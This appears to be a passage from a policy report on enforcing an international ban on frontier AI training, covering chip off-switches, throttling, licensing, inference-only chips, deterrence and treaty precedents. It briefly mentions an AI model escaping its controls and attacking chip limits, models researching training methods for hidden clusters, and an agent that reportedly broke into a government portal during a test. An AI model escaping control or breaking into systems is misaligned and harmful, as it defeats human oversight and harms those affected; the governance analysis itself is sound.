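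But mines mostly fail one at a time, because of a faulty part or a soft landing. Chips of the same type have the same circuits and software, so a method that defeats the limit on one will probably work on the rest. If the company has a 1% chance of finding such a method, it has a 1% chance of being able to use all 100,000 chips and finish in 29 days. The average number of unlocked chips is 1,000 whether chips fail separately or together, but the danger is very different.

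The company may also want the limit to fail. Armies generally have no reason to stop their own mines from expiring, but a developer that expects to make billions from a forbidden model has a strong incentive to break the limits on its chips, and could have years to do it. Leaving a feature out of the chip should be safer than locking it, because the developer might find a way to unlock it.

### Off-switches and throttling

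An embedded off-switch is a small module that shuts a chip down when it receives a command with a valid cryptographic signature. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) object that such a switch also stops harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. They propose throttling instead, which slows the chip by a chosen amount.

Their method works because an AI chip has to move a lot of data between its memory and its processors. The chip keeps data it will soon need in a cache, a small store it can reach quickly. Ma and Forzani reduce the cache's size, delay its replies or restrict how much data it sends. They can also restrict access to the memory that each group of processors uses for its own work.

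Limits on a chip's cache size and speed have been tested on a simulated Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, running language models. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the reading of a user's request by up to 80% but had almost no effect on writing the answer. Making the cache take eight times as long to return data slowed the writing but had almost no effect on the reading, so a regulator would want both controls. The controls needed negligible extra circuitry, and performance settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a ten-thousandth of a second at the A100's normal speed.

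These are good results for a simulation, but they concern inference, so they don't show how much throttling would slow training. Ma and Forzani also assume that an attacker may physically possess the chip but can't alter its circuits. This is reasonable for an AI model that has escaped its controls, but much less safe for a government with its own chip laboratories.

If training slowed by the same 80%, 100,000 chips would take 145 days instead of 29 to reach the example ban's limit. The extra four months would help inspectors. But the hidden group with 16 chips described earlier would still get more than five million tokens a day from its annex model, which is probably enough to keep hacking.

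Neither control helps until something triggers it. Ma and Forzani suggest that the chip itself could classify the model's behaviour, but this depends on researchers learning to interpret what happens inside a model. They also suggest that a trusted authority could send the command, but the authority would need monitoring to learn about the violation. A switch can still make the response much faster. A regulator that discovered a forbidden run on its twentieth day could stop it immediately instead of spending the run's last nine days in court.

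### Chips that need a licence

Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless someone renews its licence, much as a mine is disabled when its battery runs flat. A regulator signs a small file that names the chip and states how much work it may do. The chip checks the signature, counts down this allowance as it works and stops at zero. It needs no internet connection, since staff can bring the next licence in on a drive.

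Each licence's allowance has to be small enough that a forbidden training run would need renewals. A licence that let each chip run at full speed for a month would not enforce the example ban, because 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden run before the first renewal. If each licence covered 10^20 operations, a chip would use it up in just under three days. The same run would then need ten licences per chip, giving the regulator nine chances to refuse a renewal.

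To use those opportunities, the regulator has to know what the chips have been doing. A simple counter records how many operations a chip has performed, but not whether they were used to train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. The regulator would still need the evidence that inspectors collect, such as training records, power readings and reruns of declared work. Licensing discourages owners from withholding that evidence, because their chips stop if they don't cooperate.

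A basic version may be possible soon. In 2024 the researcher James Petrie described a design that manufacturers could add to some existing chips by updating their firmware, the software built into the device. He thought this might take about a year, and that Nvidia's H100 probably had the necessary security features. The design would be vulnerable to attacks on the hardware itself, though he expected these to be expensive and difficult to carry out reliably on thousands of chips.

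Supporters of a pause are also cautious about technical limits. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that combines offline licensing with caps on computation, fixed groupings of chips and restrictions on deploying models. They argue that the system would fail if technical limits, chip tracing or legal rules were missing. They also acknowledge that some of the mechanisms aren't ready, particularly those that require hardware changes. One of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, so they have no obvious reason to understate what the technology can do. Ma and Forzani report that most mechanisms for enforcing rules on a chip are still policy proposals rather than designs that engineers could build.

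Licensing also requires the regulator to keep its signing key secret, because anyone who stole it could license every chip in the world without attacking the hardware. Whoever controls the key can also shut down another country's data centres by not renewing their licences. Governments could require several signatures on each licence, but then any one of them could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

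The key must also still be usable after the example ban expires, because the chips will stop if nobody renews their licences. The drafters would need to provide for a final, permanent licence and decide who issues it if the regulator has closed or the parties are in dispute.

### The hardwired pause

The most ambitious plan for built-in limits would change which chips the world makes. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause, Nautilus reported. Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, all of Berkeley, summarised the plan in an article published by Mint.

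Chipmakers would stop producing training-capable chips and make inference-only chips instead. As the new chips became available, owners would give up their old ones. People could keep using approved models, but nobody could train a new frontier model for perhaps ten years.

An inference-only chip relies on the differences between running a model, called inference, and training one. In inference, a chip passes data forward through the model's layers to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass to work out how each weight should change, then updates the weights. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while inference takes about two. Training also has to keep many intermediate results in memory, and the chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates.

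Holliday told Nautilus that the new chips would restrict the operations needed for training and specialise in those needed for inference. Manufacturers could also make them run only models that had passed safety tests. A model that tried to train its successor on these chips would face the same limit as a human developer.

Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, so a chip that is good at one may still be usable for the other. The plan claims only that inference-only chips would be impractical for training, even in large numbers. How slow they need to be depends on how many one owner has and how long the pause lasts. About 1,600 ordinary chips can reach 10^26 FLOP in five years. If a company had a million inference-only chips, each would have to be at least 625 times slower at training than an ordinary chip to keep the whole fleet below that limit.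 If a country had ten million and the pause lasted ten years, each would have to be about 12,500 times slower.

A regulator could write a number like this into a specification, much as the cluster munitions treaty specifies a weight, and test sample chips against it. The testers would have to include engineers trying hard to train models on the chips, because the M85's failure rate shows that a maker's own figure can be unreliable.

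### Getting rid of the old chips

The plan does not by itself address the millions of training-capable chips that companies already own. Until owners give these up, inspectors have to find them, register them and check that they aren't training forbidden models. Fithian says that researchers have done a lot of work on tools for this, but that the tools are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable.

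The phase-out could be slow. If engineers need two years to design inference-only chips and start production, and factories then replace a quarter of the old stock each year, the last old chips would go at the end of the sixth year. The example ban expires a year before that, so inspectors would have to do most of the enforcement throughout. In a ten-year pause, the built-in limit would do most of the enforcement for the last four years. Governments could shorten the phase-out by closing data centres before replacements arrived, but the owners would lose a lot of money.

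Chips are much easier to count than copies of a model, and destroying only some of them still helps. An owner who gives up 90,000 of 100,000 chips needs 290 days for a run that used to take 29. Staged deadlines like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention would therefore work well for chips, though they make little sense for copies of a file.

Fithian expects inspectors to find most of them because expensive equipment leaves records. Manufacturers record each sale, and a business that buys $10 million of computers will normally declare them to get a large tax deduction. Smuggling cases support him only in part. According to *5G CATS* (2026), American prosecutors have charged two people in California with shipping restricted Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia between October 2022 and July 2025. On 1 October 2026, police arrested the owner of a server business, Earthmade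 Computer, over $300 million of servers that allegedly took a similar route with false paperwork. The courts may still reject these accusations.

The investigators used shipping and payment records to piece the routes together, but only months or years later. *5G CATS* says, "The chips themselves reported nothing." A buyer who spent $300 million entirely on H100s at $30,000 each would have 10,000 of them, enough to reach the example ban's limit in under ten months, so a paper trail that takes two years to follow would be too slow. New chips could come with better ways to report their location or check their owner's permission, but the chips that most need monitoring are the ones manufacturers have already sold.

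### Why the authors expect ten years

The case for a long pause depends on how hard it is to make advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print them, and shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML gets its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the high-bandwidth memory in today's leading AI chips comes from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex.

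Fithian says China has probably come closest to making everything itself, because export controls have cut it off from foreign suppliers. But it can build only the second-best type of lithography machine and still needs imported components. He also claims that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

The argument also depends on how large a violation would have to be. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. In the Mint article, he and his co-authors say that a significantly better model would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Throughout that time, a violator would have to convince everyone that the chips were being used for something else, such as serving customers. Fithian and his co-authors accept that nobody may ever notice a small model being trained on a single computer, but they don't think that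 matters.

This argument is convincing for the first few years. It weakens as training becomes more efficient, and the proposed length of the pause depends on how fast that happens. Training Astra took roughly 500,000 chip-months. If efficiency kept tripling each year, training an equally good model after ten years would take eight or nine chip-months, or about two weeks on 16 chips. At half that pace of progress, it would take about 2,100 chip-months, or two months on 1,000 chips. A violator would want a better model than Astra, which would take more chip-months. Still, a chip register must be much more accurate if 1,000 missing chips matter than if only 100,000 do. Ten years seems plausible if the pause also slows research considerably, and optimistic if it doesn't.

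The plan has a clear advantage over a pause that limits training but allows the production of ordinary chips to continue. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two rival countries in which the amount of computing power doubles every six months. The longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that secretly resumes development can progress. At the start, the country behind would need twelve months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, but after two years it would need less than six. In Gan's example, this time falls below about seven months in month 19, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating then costs more than either country gains from the agreement.

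The numbers are illustrative, since Gan took several from a scenario and assumed others. But the mechanism applies to any pause during which companies keep buying training-capable chips. At Gan's growth rate, they would have about a thousand times as much computing power after five years. If they bought inference-only chips instead, each new chip would add hardly anything to the computing power a country could use for training.

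A hardwired pause would also make the ban's expiry less abrupt. When the example ban lapses, the owner of 100,000 ordinary chips can exceed the old limit within a month. If the world had replaced those chips with hardwired ones, developers would first need new chips, and other governments would see factories switch over to making them. But leaders also couldn't end the pause quickly if safety research succeeded sooner than expected.

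Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks of superintelligence very small would take many years of slower development, so a pause this long would suit people who share his view. Amodei, whom he quotes, calls a pause infeasible. The hardwired pause is a good technical answer to that objection, at least if the United States and China both want to stop. The proposal covers only that case, and Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part.

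### The scientific preserves

The proposal for a hardwired pause includes an exemption for research. With enough international cooperation, governments could set up "scientific preserves" where researchers use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. A preserve is a kind of retained stock, and it raises the same questions about size and approval as the retained copies in the example ban.

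The simplest safeguard is to limit the number of chips. About 800 ordinary chips would have to run continuously for ten years to reach the limit of 10^26 FLOP, so a preserve with fewer chips couldn't exceed it in that time, even if its staff ignored every other rule. That might be too few chips for some safety research. A preserve with 10,000 chips could do much more, but inspectors would have to monitor its computations because it could reach the limit in 290 days.

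Transparency is harder to judge. If researchers publish their code and results, other countries can see that the preserve isn't hiding a frontier project. But a published method that lets developers train with less compute also helps anyone with hidden chips. Reviewers could keep such methods unpublished while letting inspectors from each country read them, although this would make the work less transparent to everyone else.

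### Chips that contain one model

The strictest kind of inference-only chip has a single model built into it. Taalas, a Toronto company, makes one called the HC1, which carries Meta's small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. The HC1's weights are part of its circuits, so nobody can load a different model onto it, as they could with an ordinary chip that reads weights from memory.

This makes the chip extremely fast. Taalas says it produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, while drawing about 200 watts. AI Central's *Hardwired* notes that these are the company's own figures, and nobody had published independent tests when the newsletter appeared. In August 2026 the chipmaker AMD announced that it would buy Taalas (Mali, 2026, *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference*).

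Few customers currently want a chip whose model will be out of date within months. The hardwired pause proposal predicts that this will change if nobody is training new frontier models. It also warns that the developers of existing models could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulate them. A company whose model was in millions of chips would face little competition during the pause.

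The HC1 uses neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors together in today's leading AI chips. If data centres switched to chips like the HC1, regulators could treat an order for high-bandwidth memory as a reason to ask questions. This check wouldn't work if other types of inference-only chip also needed that memory.

Llama 3.1 8B is far smaller than frontier models. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 chips of the same capacity, which would draw 25 kilowatts in total, no more than a few ordinary servers use. The chips would have to work together on each answer, so we can't infer their speed from the HC1's.

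Sources disagree about how fixed such a model is. ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*, an article in the Finnish trade press, says nobody can correct or fine-tune it without making a new chip. AI Central reports that the HC1 also has some ordinary memory, which can hold adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour). An owner may therefore be able to change what the model does, even though the weights in the circuits are permanent. Regulators who approved the original model would have to check the adapters too, or insist on chips that can't hold any.

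Permanence could also be a problem, because a regulator might discover a dangerous skill only after a factory had built the model into a million chips. A data centre could add a classifier, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, to screen requests before they reach the chip. But if a chip's owner didn't want the screening, the only remedy would be to collect and destroy the chip.

Chips with a model's weights built in would be straightforward to destroy. An inspector can count them and watch someone shred them, and making another one takes an advanced factory. But the developer will also have the weights as a file, since the factory needed them to design the chip, and that file is as easy to copy as any other.

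### What people would still have to watch

| Mechanism | What it does | State of development | What still needs watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Stops a chip on command | Mostly proposals | Violations that justify the command; the signing key |
| Throttling | Slows a chip on command | Simulated on one type of chip, for inference | Violations that justify it; tampering |
| Offline licensing | Stops a chip when its allowance runs out | Designs exist; a basic version may work on some current chips | What the chips computed; the signing key |
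| Inference-only chip | Makes training too slow to be useful | General-purpose version still needed | Factories, old chips and the use of models |
| One-model chip | Runs only the model in its circuits, perhaps with adapters | On the market with a small model | Factories, old chips, adapters and the use of the model |

The hardwired pause comes closest to replacing inspectors at data centres. If every chip in a building is too slow to train a large model, inspectors can enforce a training limit without examining what the chips compute. Monthly visits to 1,325 large data centres would take about 640 inspectors, by the earlier estimate. If nine-tenths of those sites had only inference-only chips and needed one visit a year, about 110 inspectors would be enough. They would still need the yearly visit to check that nobody had moved ordinary chips in.

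Some of the saved effort would go into monitoring chip factories. An inference-only chip and a training-capable one may come off the same production line, so inspectors would need to compare finished chips with the approved design and account for everything the factory made. The plan lists strict monitoring of chip production among its conditions. Because there are few factories, this is a much smaller job than watching every data centre. But mistakes would be more serious, since a design with a hidden training feature could reach thousands of sites before anyone noticed. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a blunt fallback in which governments halt production at any factory that inspectors can't track.

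Monitors would need to watch the old chips until the last registered one is gone, and probably afterwards, because some will be missing from the register. A violator who had hidden some before the pause could still run the small secret experiments that Scher describes. But if the monitored clusters contained only inference-only chips, the violator couldn't use those clusters for the full training run and would have only the hidden chips to train on.

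The largest gap in built-in limits is the harmful use of models that already exist. A chip designed for fast, cheap inference also runs a dangerous model quickly and cheaply. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), if catastrophically dangerous systems existed, inspectors would also have to monitor inference. They could look for forbidden work or check that the chips run only approved models.

Chips that run only approved models would do the second of these checks automatically. They would be a substitute for an inspector only at sites without older chips, since two ordinary servers are enough to run a trillion-parameter model. They also wouldn't reveal what people were doing with an approved model.

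Inference-only chips also wouldn't stop models from doing AI research. As Holliday says, a model can't train its successor on them, but it could still look for better training methods, write the code and have the experiments run on a small hidden cluster. A pause that made inference very cheap might therefore speed up the efficiency gains that shorten the pause, unless somebody checked whether models were doing this kind of work.

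Built-in limits would help with some of the example ban's rules much more than others. Inference-only chips could eventually enforce most of the training limit, although five years is hardly long enough to introduce them. They would do little to take the annex models out of service or to make anyone erase the weights. Licences or throttling could cap the work done by the 64 chips at each site with retained copies. That seems a sensible first use, because the sites are few, inspectors already know where they are, and the researchers have agreed to follow the rules.

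Cheaper monitoring may also keep an agreement alive for longer. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the period in which cooperation makes sense for both countries from about 19 months to 32. If the cost doubles, an agreement isn't worthwhile even at the start. Even 32 months is only slightly more than half the length of the example ban, but Gan's model assumes that computing power keeps growing. Replacing ordinary chips would both reduce what inspectors have to check and slow the growth in the computing power a cheater could use.

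## Why would governments and companies comply?

Cheaper monitoring helps only if governments and companies have reasons to obey the ban. They usually obey because they would probably lose more by cheating than they would gain. This works for most banned products, but it may fail for advanced AI if a government thinks that whoever builds it first will be too powerful to punish.

### When cheating does not pay

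Suppose a violator gains *G* if nobody detects the violation. If others detect it in time to act, the violator gains nothing and loses *L*. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating does not pay when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

The simpler condition used for the example ban, *p* × *L* > *G*, assumed that violators keep their gains even after they are caught. Dropping that assumption lowers the minimum penalty. For a company that expects to gain $10 billion and has a one in four chance of being caught, it falls from $40 billion to $30 billion.

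The probability of detection, *p*, has to exceed 25% if the loss is three times the gain, and 90% if the gain is nine times the loss. Few inspectorates could promise to detect more than 90% of violations.

Repeated inspections make cheating more likely to be caught. If inspectors have a 20% chance each year of finding a hidden copy of an annex model, the chance that they miss it five years in a row is 0.8^5, or about 33%. They therefore have a 67% chance of finding it before the example ban expires. That is more than enough to deter cheating if the loss from being caught is three times the gain from getting away with it, and just enough if the gain is twice the loss.

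| Gain compared with loss | Chance of detection needed | Yearly chance needed over five years |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 25% | 6% |
| Equal | 50% | 13% |
| Three times | 75% | 24% |
| Nine times | 90% | 37% |
| 99 times | 99% | 60% |

The figures in the last column hold only if the violation continues for all five years and each inspection has an independent chance of finding it. A hidden copy might well last that long, but yearly inspections would usually miss a 29-day training run. Late detection is also less useful, because a company caught in the fifth year may already have used the model for four.

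### What a decisive lead would change

On 20 November 2026 Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. A leader who believes this will put a very high value on *G* and may expect *L* to be small, since a country with a decisive lead might be able to ignore sanctions or defeat anyone who tried to impose them. As *G* grows and *L* shrinks, the necessary chance of detection approaches 100%.

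The belief also makes it dangerous to obey the ban. Suppose there is a chance *r* that a rival cheats without anyone noticing, and that a country which has kept its word then loses *S*. If cheating itself would protect the country from that loss, cheating does not pay when

*p* > (*G* + *r* × *S*) / (*G* + *L*).

In the easy case above, the loss is three times the gain, so *p* has to exceed 25%. That threshold rises to 75% if falling behind would be 20 times as bad as winning would be good and there is a 10% chance that the rival is secretly cheating. If that chance is 20%, the threshold is 125%, so even certain detection would not deter cheating. Each government therefore needs good evidence about the other's behaviour as well as a fear of getting caught.

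People who want a halt reply that this calculation leaves out the risk of losing control of the system. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10%. If a leader accepts that figure and thinks the disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, the expected gain from building the system is zero:

0.9 × *G* − 0.1 × 9*G* = 0.

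A leader who thought the disaster any worse than that would not want to win the race, even with no inspectors at all.

This is a good reply, but it works only if the leader expects everyone else to stop too. If a rival is going to build the system anyway, staying out of the race does little to reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem and give the example of Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation but has suggested that he takes part because the race would go on without him. If the American and Chinese governments share this fear, they may both want a ban, but each will still want to inspect the other. Scher and colleagues judged that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

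### How members left the Mine Ban Treaty

Five countries left the Mine Ban Treaty openly, through formal withdrawal. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Withdrawal takes effect after six months, so the Baltic states left on 27 December, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states all said that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had changed their security, UN News (2025) reported. Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* adds that Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave after the United States suggested it might attach conditions to its promise to defend its NATO allies. The Baltic states had joined the treaty between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland in 2012, according to Delval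 and Rogers's *Legality and Reality* (2025). Mines must have seemed much less useful to them then than after 2022.

The countries that left the landmine treaty faced few consequences. At least 22 members expressed concern, as did the UN secretary-general and more than 100 Nobel laureates, but the treaty does not penalize lawful withdrawal. The withdrawals have more serious consequences for the ban itself. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, starting in 2026, and Finland plans to start making one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's order alone equals more than a quarter of all the mines that the treaty's members have destroyed since the 1990s.

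Ukraine couldn't leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the country is fighting a war. It announced its withdrawal on 29 June 2025. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russia had never joined the treaty and used mines "with extreme cynicism", The Washington Times (2025) reported. On 18 July Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the treaty. Members including Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia formally objected. At their meeting in Geneva that December, the members concluded that the treaty does not allow suspension and that Ukraine is still bound by it, according to NPA's *States Parties Affirm*.

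The decision settled the legal question but did not determine what Ukraine did. The National reports that Landmine Monitor 2026 found Ukraine using and producing anti-personnel mines, including 3D-printed and drone-dropped ones. Its allies were very unlikely to punish a country defending itself against an invasion, so *L* was close to zero even though *p* was close to one.

The members that left the Mine Ban Treaty, and the one that tried to suspend it, all border Russia, which uses mines and never joined. An AI ban would be vulnerable in the same way if a major power stayed outside it. A government that saw a hostile neighbour train stronger models might decide that staying in the ban was too dangerous, and a rule against leaving during a war would not keep it in for long. Most members stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty, however. It still has 162 members, and Lebanon joined during a conflict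 of its own.

### Why the Montreal Protocol held

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has done much better. It phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has joined it.

The Montreal Protocol gave countries financial reasons to join. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries that haven't joined, so an outsider loses most of its suppliers and customers. A fund that members agreed to create in 1990 helps developing countries pay for new equipment and substitutes. Those countries also had until 2010 to stop producing CFCs, while richer ones had to stop by 1996.

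The Montreal Protocol relies on governments to report their own production, but anyone can measure CFCs in the air. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 25% since 2012. Governments had reported almost no production, so somebody had to be making it illegally. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. They used measurements from South Korea and Japan, so they didn't need China's permission.

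China inspected foam factories and closed illegal production sites. Between 2018 and 2019 global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, roughly to their level before the increase. Other members imposed no trade sanctions on China. They didn't need to, because the factories had used the chemical to save money, legal substitutes existed, and the Chinese government had little to gain from protecting the factories.

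The trade rule would suit an AI ban quite well, since so few companies make advanced chips and the machines that print them that a country outside the ban would struggle to buy either. An AI ban could also have an equivalent of the fund: Scher and colleagues suggest offering member countries security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. But chips release nothing into the air that a foreign laboratory can measure, so inspectors would depend much more on access to a country's territory.

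In the CFC-11 case, more than five years passed between the start of the increase in emissions and its publication. If a violation of the example ban began on the first day and took as long to find, the ban would end before anyone found it. The protocol also banned something that nobody needed very much, whereas many people think advanced AI will be the most valuable technology ever built.

### Penalties for companies and for countries

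Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year prison terms in their bill to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

For a company, *L* can't be much larger than the value of everything it owns, even if it loses its authorisation to operate. If its leaders think a forbidden model would make the company ten times as valuable, the gain is nine times the loss, and the chance of detection has to exceed 90% to deter them. The threat of prison makes deterrence considerably easier, because executives would lose something the company can't compensate them for. Executives who expect to be rich anyway might be very reluctant to risk 20 years in prison for more money. The threat could also lead junior employees to refuse to take part, or to report the violation before anyone accuses them of helping.

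None of this works on a government. Scher and colleagues propose that the coalition start with diplomacy and economic sanctions against a country working towards superintelligence. If these failed, coalition members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. That phrase is broad enough to include cyberattacks, sabotage and air strikes. The proposal compares such disruption to past interventions against countries that broke arms control and non-proliferation agreements.

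A ban enforced only in the United States and China would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The example ban lasts five years, so the two countries would have to get other countries to join, or stop them, well before it expired.

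The coalition would find it hardest to punish its leading members, the United States and China. No combination of countries could impose sanctions on either without greatly harming itself. The most credible penalty is that if one resumes development, the other will too. Either would readily carry out this threat, and doing so would deprive the violator of the lead it hoped to gain. But it would also end the ban, so the threat is useful only for deterring violations.

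### Objections to using force

The threat of force helped persuade Syria to give up the chemical weapons it declared in 2013, though not the ones it hid. Supporters of a similar threat against AI projects can argue that nobody will have to carry it out if it is credible. Scher and colleagues think global enforcement is justified because anyone who built superintelligence would threaten everyone else.

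One objection is that force could start the kind of war the ban is meant to help prevent. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country might lead to a nuclear exchange. The coalition could therefore use force safely only against weaker countries, which are less likely to be building superintelligence and more likely to resent a rule that stronger countries don't apply to themselves.

Mistakes are another problem. Suppose one of 1,000 large data centres is hosting a secret, forbidden run. If monitors detect 90% of violations and wrongly accuse 1% of innocent sites, they will accuse about ten innocent sites and probably the guilty one. Only about one accusation in twelve would be correct, which is enough to justify an inspection but far too low to justify a missile strike.

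Force also works much better against buildings than against files. Bombing a data centre would stop a training run, but a government with a copy of the weights elsewhere could resume the run once it found more chips. It would probably be more secretive the second time. After the attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, so inspectors could see less of its programme than before.

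Enforcing the limit by force may also be illegal. The United Nations Charter allows countries to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The United States, China and Russia can each veto an authorisation, and it is doubtful whether a training run that might become dangerous in a year counts as an armed attack for self-defence. A country that never joined the treaty could also reasonably object that it never agreed to the limit.

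These objections are strongest against a ban that uses force as a routine penalty, and weaker against one that uses it only as a last resort, after inspectors have confirmed a violation and the government has refused to stop. But by then, there might be little breakout time left. A coalition that cut off chips, equipment and repairs early might avoid having to choose between going to war and allowing a dangerous model.

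### Where the United States and China stand

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit its development. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI before Trump's September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). At the summit, Xi urged safeguards that would keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026), so their positions may have differed more than Trump suggested.

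On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. China confirmed both the next day, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would cover how to test advanced models before release and preserve human control. He didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

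The channel could be useful even without a ban. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American power station during a test, as OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian government portal, Beijing would need a quick way to explain that the break-in wasn't an attack. But the investor Stephen Wu told AFP that a lot depends on how the text defines an incident and who answers at each end (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times).

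Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" on AI, because it "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details.

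This is a change from September, but Trump still refuses to slow down. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He told a Fox News reporter that he was open to reasonable rules, but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He would probably oppose a ban on larger training runs on those grounds. Bessent said that the United States is ahead in the AI race and "must stay ahead", and he described American laboratories as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

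The United States and China are also still competing over chips. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. The chip controls give the United States some of the tools a coalition would need. But Chinese officials could easily see a ban on large training runs as another way to hold their country back, especially if it froze the American lead.

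Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, but Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". That seems right on the evidence so far, because the governments have chosen subjects on which they can cooperate without giving anything up, and they haven't yet tested whether either would let the other inspect a data centre. A shared method for testing models would be a modest start, and a later treaty could use it.

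### The cost of stopping first

Companies have a similar problem to governments. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets for itself on dangerous models, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Under the version that replaced it, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

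In a made-up example of why a company might comply, two companies each choose whether to stop developing a dangerous model. The table gives the value of each outcome to the company making the choice, including what it would pay for the safety of both stopping.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | $12 billion | $4 billion |
| Company continues | $16 billion | $10 billion |

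The company does better by continuing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons in the same way, so both continue and get $10 billion, although they would get $12 billion if both stopped. A unilateral promise to stop costs the company $6 billion, and the rival still has the dangerous model.

Under a binding rule, a company that is certain to be fined more than $6 billion for continuing does better to stop, whatever its rival does. If the regulator has only a 50% chance of catching the company, and the company keeps its gains even if caught, the fine has to exceed $12 billion. The rule also protects companies from the suspicion that they are stopping together to keep prices high, which could break competition law.

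Public concern alone doesn't seem to be enough to make companies comply. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay on 22 November that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, VOA reported. He called on researchers to leave the "default path". Meta is still competing to build more powerful models, and one executive's essay does not change what rivals would gain if Meta stopped.

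The White House accord that six large AI companies have signed does not solve this either. At a meeting on 3 December 2026, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Auditors may find problems that a company would otherwise miss. But the accord is voluntary, the companies choose and pay the auditors, and these commitments do not require anyone to stop training a model.

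Companies sometimes stop without a law. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work in 2026, and Anthropic announced its pre-training delay nine months after it weakened its pledge. But those pauses lasted only weeks. A company that is three months ahead can stop for six weeks and still lead, and it may save money if the delay prevents an expensive security failure. The same company would fall far behind during a five-year ban that its competitors ignored.

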